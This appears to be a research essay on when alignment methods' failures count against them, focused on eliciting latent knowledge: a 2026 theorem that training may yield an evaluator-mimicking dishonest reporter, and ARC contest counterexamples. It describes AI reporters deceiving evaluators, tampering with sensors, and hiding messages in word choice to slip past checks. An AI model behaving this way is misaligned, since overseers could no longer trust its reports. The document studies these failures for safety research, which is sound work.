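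*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* also requires that the system be unable to make the assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) shows what can happen otherwise. In its example, a system must grant every request one step later, on the assumption that requests keep coming forever and that nobody makes a new request before the system grants the last one. A system that never grants anything meets this requirement because it makes the assumption false. After the first request, nobody can make another without violating the assumption, and if nobody does, the requests stop, which also violates it.

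In Christiano's camera story, a designer might assume that the cameras are always accurate. A system that tampers with them would then make the assumption false and so excuse its own failure. To prevent this, the designer could assume only that the cameras are accurate when the system starts. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) avoids the problem by using assumptions about the system's inputs alone. It notes that these suit environments that don't react to the system. The people and computers around a powerful AI system usually do react to it.

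### Checking assumptions against evidence

One reply to the worry about convenient assumptions is that other people can read an assumption and test it. A list of comparators can be public too, but an assumption such as "there is always a light" describes the room, so anyone can check it by looking.

Christiano expects most alignment methods to depend on some facts that researchers have to measure. For example, a method might assume that models can do certain tasks easily enough, such as modeling some aspects of human preferences. He considers this kind of assumption unusually easy to check, because if the models of 2021 could do a task, later models probably could too.

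Critics can also find gaps in a stated assumption without running an experiment. Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography had not made Christiano more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano answered that for almost any practical system with a security proof, he would expect a layperson with a theoretical background to find possible attacks the proof doesn't rule out. He suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. After skimming a paper on its security, he guessed that the writers already knew of attacks outside their model. He had not carried out the test, but if he is right, the gaps in a security proof are fairly easy to find. He thinks the main problem is that people usually don't prioritize security.

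The strategy-stealing assumption is much harder to test because it concerns the long-run effects of powerful unaligned systems, and people might learn it was false only after losing control. Critics have named specific ways it could fail, such as poor coordination, and researchers can study some of these beforehand. But an assumption like this still gives much less assurance than one about a light.

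### Assuming that some comparator succeeds

A relative standard with a fixed list of permitted comparators also amounts to assuming that at least one of them succeeds. The set A then consists of the worlds where this assumption holds.

*The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) and *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) both describe a standard of this kind, called *good-enough synthesis*. In ordinary synthesis, a single input sequence with no acceptable output makes the task impossible. For example, a machine may be unable to do its job if nobody ever refills its water canister. Good-enough synthesis requires success only on input sequences that have an acceptable output sequence.

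This is the relative standard with every possible behavior as a comparator, and the trivial-algorithm problem affects it too. Suppose a program has to predict its next input at each step. Every complete input sequence has a correct output sequence, so every failure counts against the program under this standard, but no program can predict every input.

In this field, however, an algorithm can check whether a standard is attainable. The requirements must be written as a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that uses numbers called priorities to accept or reject infinite sequences. *The 2-Token Theorem* shows that for any fixed number of priorities, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some program meets the good-enough standard. Nobody has described an AI system's real surroundings as an automaton of this kind.

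Assuming that some comparator succeeds also does little to help a person decide whether to run a system. If "always left" is the only comparator, this means assuming that the left button is safe. A person in the dark can't check that, and wouldn't need the system if they could. If the list of comparators is long, finding out whether any would succeed could be as hard as solving the original problem.

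A method can meet the standard without determining whether the assumption holds, and judges may be able to settle the question once they know which button was safe. If they can't, the designer can excuse any failure by claiming that no permitted comparator would have succeeded, and a critic can disprove this only by finding one that would have. To avoid such disputes, the designer can look for a checkable condition that guarantees some comparator succeeds. An accurate light guarantees that "follow the light, otherwise left" succeeds, so the designer can state the assumption about the light and leave out the comparator.

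## Where the restrictions give different verdicts

A 2026 theorem makes a more realistic test of the restrictions than the two buttons do. It concerns checking whether an AI system's answers match its beliefs, which is much harder than checking whether a room has a working light, especially when the answers are about things the system's developers can't observe.

### An honest weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed with their reporter. The task is to find a training strategy that produces a capable AI system that honestly reports its beliefs, including those about *latent* variables, which the developers don't observe.

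A *causal influence diagram* represents the system's surroundings as a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. Its nodes stand for facts about the environment, the agent's decisions and the training reward. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

In the main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to the measurements and from there to the AI's answer. But nobody records the sunshine, so no arrow runs from it to the reward, and the developers can't directly reward a correct answer about it.

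The weather reports can also change after training. They might come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call such changes distributional shifts, and they define an agent as a map that gives a policy for each shift. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them.

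An answer is *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it observes, and *truthful* if it is correct. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest call that isn't truthful.

During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. Suppose it calls a day sunny whenever the temperature is above 15°C, and this is right at every station used in training. An honest agent that understands the weather then earns full reward, and so does an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. At a tropical station, a day can be hot but overcast, which an agent can infer from heavy rainfall. On such a day, the honest agent says the sun was not shining, while the simulator says it was.

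### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three conditions:

- The training reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, but does make some on at least one other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

Under these conditions, the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator.

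1. On every training distribution, the evaluator's most probable verdict is also the most probable truth. The same policies are therefore optimal for both goals.
2. Take an agent that has a correct model of the environment and always aims to match the evaluator. By step 1, it is robustly capable on the training distributions.
3. Since the strategy is indifferent between such agents, it may output this one.
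4. On some other distribution, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. There the agent gives the evaluator's answer while considering another answer more probable, which is dishonest.

The theorem depends mostly on the indifference condition. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", its algorithm may output either. The theorem therefore gives no probability of dishonesty. A real training algorithm might almost always produce honest agents. If developers found this out, the strategy would no longer be indifferent, even though the algorithm had not changed.

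A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, then under some technical conditions every agent that is robustly capable for the training reward is dishonest, because copying the mistakes earns more reward. If success requires both honesty and the highest reward, no comparator succeeds either, so the failure does not count against the method even under the unrestricted relative standard.

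### Could the strategy output an agent written in advance?

Friedl and colleagues define the problem for a given starting agent and environment. A training algorithm is any map that takes the starting agent and a dataset and outputs an agent. Such a map can ignore both inputs and always output the same agent.

For any environment, some agent has a correct model and gives the most probable answer to every question after every shift. (The theorem's proof relies on the existence of a similar agent that matches the evaluator.) A strategy that always outputs this honest agent appears to solve the problem as defined. This strategy is a hard-coded algorithm, with the environment in place of the world.

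The paper doesn't discuss this strategy, and its definition of a training strategy doesn't exclude it. The strategy falls outside the theorem only because it can output just one agent and so isn't indifferent.

The abstract leaves out the indifference condition and makes a stronger claim, that no feedback-based strategy depending only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. The constant strategy ignores feedback, so perhaps it doesn't count as feedback-based. But the developers could make it use feedback by training as usual, collecting the agents that earned full reward, and outputting the pre-written honest agent if it is among them. It always would be, because the evaluator is correct throughout training. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the abstract's claim.

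Requiring one strategy to work in many environments would exclude the pre-written agent. Two environments could match at every training station but differ in what heavy rain at a tropical station implies about the sun. The pre-written agent would have the same model of the weather in both, so it would be wrong about one. It could still be honest there by reporting its mistaken belief, but it would not be capable at tasks that depend on the difference.

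Friedl and colleagues also remark that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is "always attainable", even for agents with limited knowledge. This is consistent with their theorem, because an honest agent can exist in every environment even if no training strategy is guaranteed to find it.

### Choosing which unit to read

A smaller example makes it easier to compare the weather reporter with the buttons. Suppose the trained network contains two units, one holding its belief about the sun and the other its prediction of the evaluator's guess. The two match on every training report but can differ at the tropical station. The belief is in unit 1 in some worlds and in unit 2 in others. The method must attach a reporter that reads out one of the units.

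A method that has only the answers to training questions can't tell which unit holds the belief, just as a system in the dark can't tell which button to press. If the belief is in unit 2, "read unit 1" fails and "read unit 2" succeeds only by luck. A standard that excuses an unlucky guess between the buttons therefore also excuses the choice of unit 1.

The developers could compare the two reporters' answers outside training, where they disagree, and prefer the reporter whose answers vary more between situations that look identical to people. An honest reporter's answers could vary in this way because it can distinguish a safe diamond from a convincing fake. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 contest entries on how to elicit such knowledge, rejects this idea because a dishonest reporter could use the network's internal state as a source of random numbers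 and invent differences that fit what people see.

Suppose the method and its comparators can now inspect the network's weights, and the weights determine which unit holds the belief. Worlds with the belief in unit 1 then look different from worlds with the belief in unit 2. "Read unit 2" succeeds in every world that has these weights, so it qualifies as a comparator under the look-alike sets, and the failure of "read unit 1" counts.

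But there may be no known way to tell from the weights which unit holds the belief. The developers would then have all the information they need but be unable to use it, as with the distant digit of pi. Because they have access to the internals, they can't blame the failure on missing information, but it may still be excusable under a standard that requires someone to be able to justify the comparator.

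### Attempts to use the internals

Christiano and colleagues think that information beyond behavior is probably necessary, because many reporters do well in training and some of them behave badly later. They considered several ways to use the network's internal computation and found a counterexample to each.

One proposal was to penalize complicated reporters. But a reporter that translates the network's beliefs may become more complicated as the network grows, while a reporter that simulates a person needs a model of how that person thinks, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the network. For a large enough network, the penalty could therefore favor the simulator.

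Another proposal was to penalize reporters that rely on late stages of the network's computation, since the predicted video comes last. But suppose a robber tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the network has predicted the tampering, it can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it needs further computation to predict whether the robber takes it. A reporter that answers as early as possible may therefore report what people will believe.

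One prize-winning entry suggested penalizing sudden changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a robber might put a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. An honest reporter's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, while those of a reporter simulating a human viewer flip when the screen becomes undetectable. The Alignment Research Center replied that a network might store facts as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small internal change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers could then change more suddenly than the simulator's.

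Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the network's beliefs. Nobody has shown that this holds for real networks in general. The counterexamples refute particular ways of reading a network, and a different way might still work.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still relies on evaluators. It proposes telling a language model during training how good the oversight is, over a range of levels, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea and warned that a model might learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in training but still misses some tampering. If each judgment is labeled with its level of oversight, the model might treat a label that no real evaluator could produce as an accident. The ideal evaluator supplies no training data, so if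 training favors none of these ways of generalizing, the reasoning behind the theorem applies again.

### Comparing the verdicts

The table below applies the restrictions to failures in five cases, with the reporter case split in two. In every case, the method picks left when the correct choice was right, or unit 1 when the correct choice was unit 2. "The trap" refers to the pair of doors with no clue and no way back. The last column assumes that the weights are available but nobody knows how to read them.

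For the agreed list, I assume a single comparator that uses any clue people know how to read and otherwise picks left or unit 1. The stated assumption is that an accurate clue of this kind exists. Bounded optimality treats the possible worlds as equally likely.

| Restriction | No hint | Light | Digit of pi | Trap | Reporter, behavior only | Reporter, weights available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
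| None | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Success in all look-alike worlds | excused | counts | counts | excused | excused | counts |
| Cap on running time | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Limit on program length | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Bounded optimality | excused | counts | counts | excused | excused | counts |
| Score averaged over relabelings | excused | counts | counts | excused | excused | counts |
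| No disaster in any world | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Someone can justify the comparator | excused | counts | excused | excused | excused | excused |
| Agreed list | excused | counts | excused | excused | excused | excused |
| Stated assumption | excused | counts | excused | excused | excused | excused |

Every row counts the failure when there is a light, as long as no world has a misleading one.

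The rows give different verdicts on a guess made without a hint because limits on length and running time restrict only the comparator's resources, while the verdicts from look-alike sets, bounded optimality and relabeling depend on how the same rule performs in the mirror-image world.

The rule against disasters counts the failure because the system could safely have done nothing. A system that does nothing would pass in the dark, at the doors, and when choosing a unit from behavior alone. It would fail with the digit of pi. A program with the correct parity stored never causes a disaster when it sees that sign, so it qualifies as a comparator.

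The trap gets the same verdicts as the dark buttons because there is no clue in either case. Adding "go right" to the agreed list would change the verdict only if the judges measure the loss from the start.

The look-alike sets, bounded optimality and relabeling no longer excuse the failure in the digit-of-pi case, because the digit is the same in every world. The restrictions in the bottom three rows still excuse it, because nobody knows which button the sign indicates.

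The reporter gets the same verdicts as the dark buttons when only behavior is available, and the same verdicts as the digit of pi when the weights are available. A real reporter could get a different verdict under the length limit, because "Read unit 2" is a very short program, while a translator for a large network might exceed any reasonable limit. The failure would then not count against the method if no other successful program was short enough. Under a cap on running time, it would still count if a program could look up stored honest answers quickly enough.

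### Does missing information excuse failure?

A disaster is just as bad when nobody could have foreseen it, so a critic might reject this excuse. That harm is a good reason not to run the system, but it doesn't help a designer choose between two methods that have the same information.

People can therefore agree in principle and still disagree about which information was available. A proof can settle part of this disagreement by describing two worlds where the method gets the same inputs but no behavior succeeds in both. Friedl and colleagues do something close to this for feedback during training, but their theorem doesn't cover developers who can also read the network.

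A reliable way of reading beliefs from a network would show that the information was available after all. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work by Burns and colleagues, who used no truth labels to find directions in a model's internal activity that track whether statements are true. This is encouraging, but a direction that tracks truth on ordinary statements might instead track what people would believe, so the informative test is on statements where the two differ. Friedl and colleagues suggest testing elicitation methods on models built to have hidden knowledge, so that researchers can check the results against known answers.

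### Does missing compute excuse failure?

The theorem doesn't apply to this question, because Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world. They mention that an AI system might know more than people because it has more compute, but leave that possibility aside.

Christiano and colleagues make the task harder by limiting computation. A solution must use about as much computation as the unaligned benchmark, both in training and when it runs. They consider using AI assistants to teach people whatever the network has learned. This could take far more computation than training the network did, and they reject the method if it does.

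A designer might reply that a method shouldn't have to achieve honesty with little computation if honesty inherently requires a lot. To support this, they would need a lower bound showing that any reporter that is honest across a broad family of networks needs much more computation than a dishonest one. The bound must cover a family because a reporter for a single network and a fixed set of questions could store the answers. An honest reporter that works across the family with little computation would refute the claim.

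Neither result exists for the general problem. Christiano gives even odds on a worst-case solution, which would have to be competitive. Those odds are compatible with a substantial chance that honesty requires too many resources to be competitive.

### Does missing mathematical knowledge excuse failure?

A designer who sees the sign about pi has no better basis for choosing a button than one in the dark. If the standard is supposed to guide a designer's choice, it should treat both designers alike. But excusing all mathematical ignorance would also excuse a method that fails at simple arithmetic. The excuse should therefore cover only what nobody could have worked out with the resources available.

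If someone computes the digit within the agreed budget, the excuse no longer applies to that problem. The excuse would be much stronger if a conversion like Rogaway's could turn any justified comparator into a solution to a famous open problem.

Something similar might be possible for the reporter. Some contest entries tried to identify a reporter that simulates people by checking whether another model could use it to predict human behavior. The Alignment Research Center objected that the simulation could be scrambled, making it hard to adapt to another task. Cryptographers widely consider such strong scrambling plausible. A proof that identifying honest reporters requires unscrambling such programs would support the excuse, but only for networks that are scrambled. Whether ordinary training produces such networks is an empirical question.

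No theorem can settle the general dispute, because it is partly about what the standard is for. Someone who wants to know how far a method falls short of the best possible program can reasonably count the failure on the sign about pi, but anyone judging whether the designer chose badly should excuse it.

### Must anyone be able to check success?

Levin's search has to check each candidate, and a comparator that someone can justify needs at least a reason to believe it works. Under the other restrictions, a comparator's success can count even if nobody would recognize it.

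Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people could recognize a correct translation of a network's beliefs, even if following it would take too long. They compare the task to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe. Ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years to work out its laws, but once people found how its parts correspond to familiar objects, the match might be obvious. They aren't satisfied with hoping for an obvious match and want a procedure that works for any network.

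One candidate is to compare a reporter's answers across many situations and look for inconsistencies. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter could always pass such checks, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, though they call this argument far from watertight.

Requiring checkable success would be reasonable if there were a check that every honest reporter passes and no dishonest reporter can pass with similar resources. If someone instead proved that every feasible check has a dishonest reporter that passes it, almost no failure would count against a method under that requirement. A third possibility is a training method that provably produces honest reporters, in which case people could rely on the proof instead of checking each reporter.

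### Who decides which worlds count?

The theorem needs only one distribution outside training on which the evaluator is wrong. If the agreed set of worlds contains no such distribution, the theorem doesn't apply. If a critic may add any distribution, they can easily find one on which any given fallible evaluator is wrong.

The contest organizers made this decision when awarding prizes. Several entries proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped another AI system with some task. A dishonest reporter could pass information to that system through its choice of words. The Alignment Research Center thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so entries that failed for this reason received only honorable mentions of $1,000.

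Other entries limited the reporter's choice of words and required its answers to be consistent. These entries failed only in a world with facts that people can't check and that hardly affect anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter could hide a message in its answers about those facts. The organizers considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. They acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls".

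Experiments could make some of these verdicts clearer by measuring whether translating a trained network's beliefs takes a longer or slower program than simulating a person's judgment. If it rarely does, many of the counterexamples describe unusual networks. That would matter to a judge who ignores improbable worlds, but not to a critic who counts every failure, however improbable. Before examining a method, the two would have to agree on how improbable a world can be and still count.
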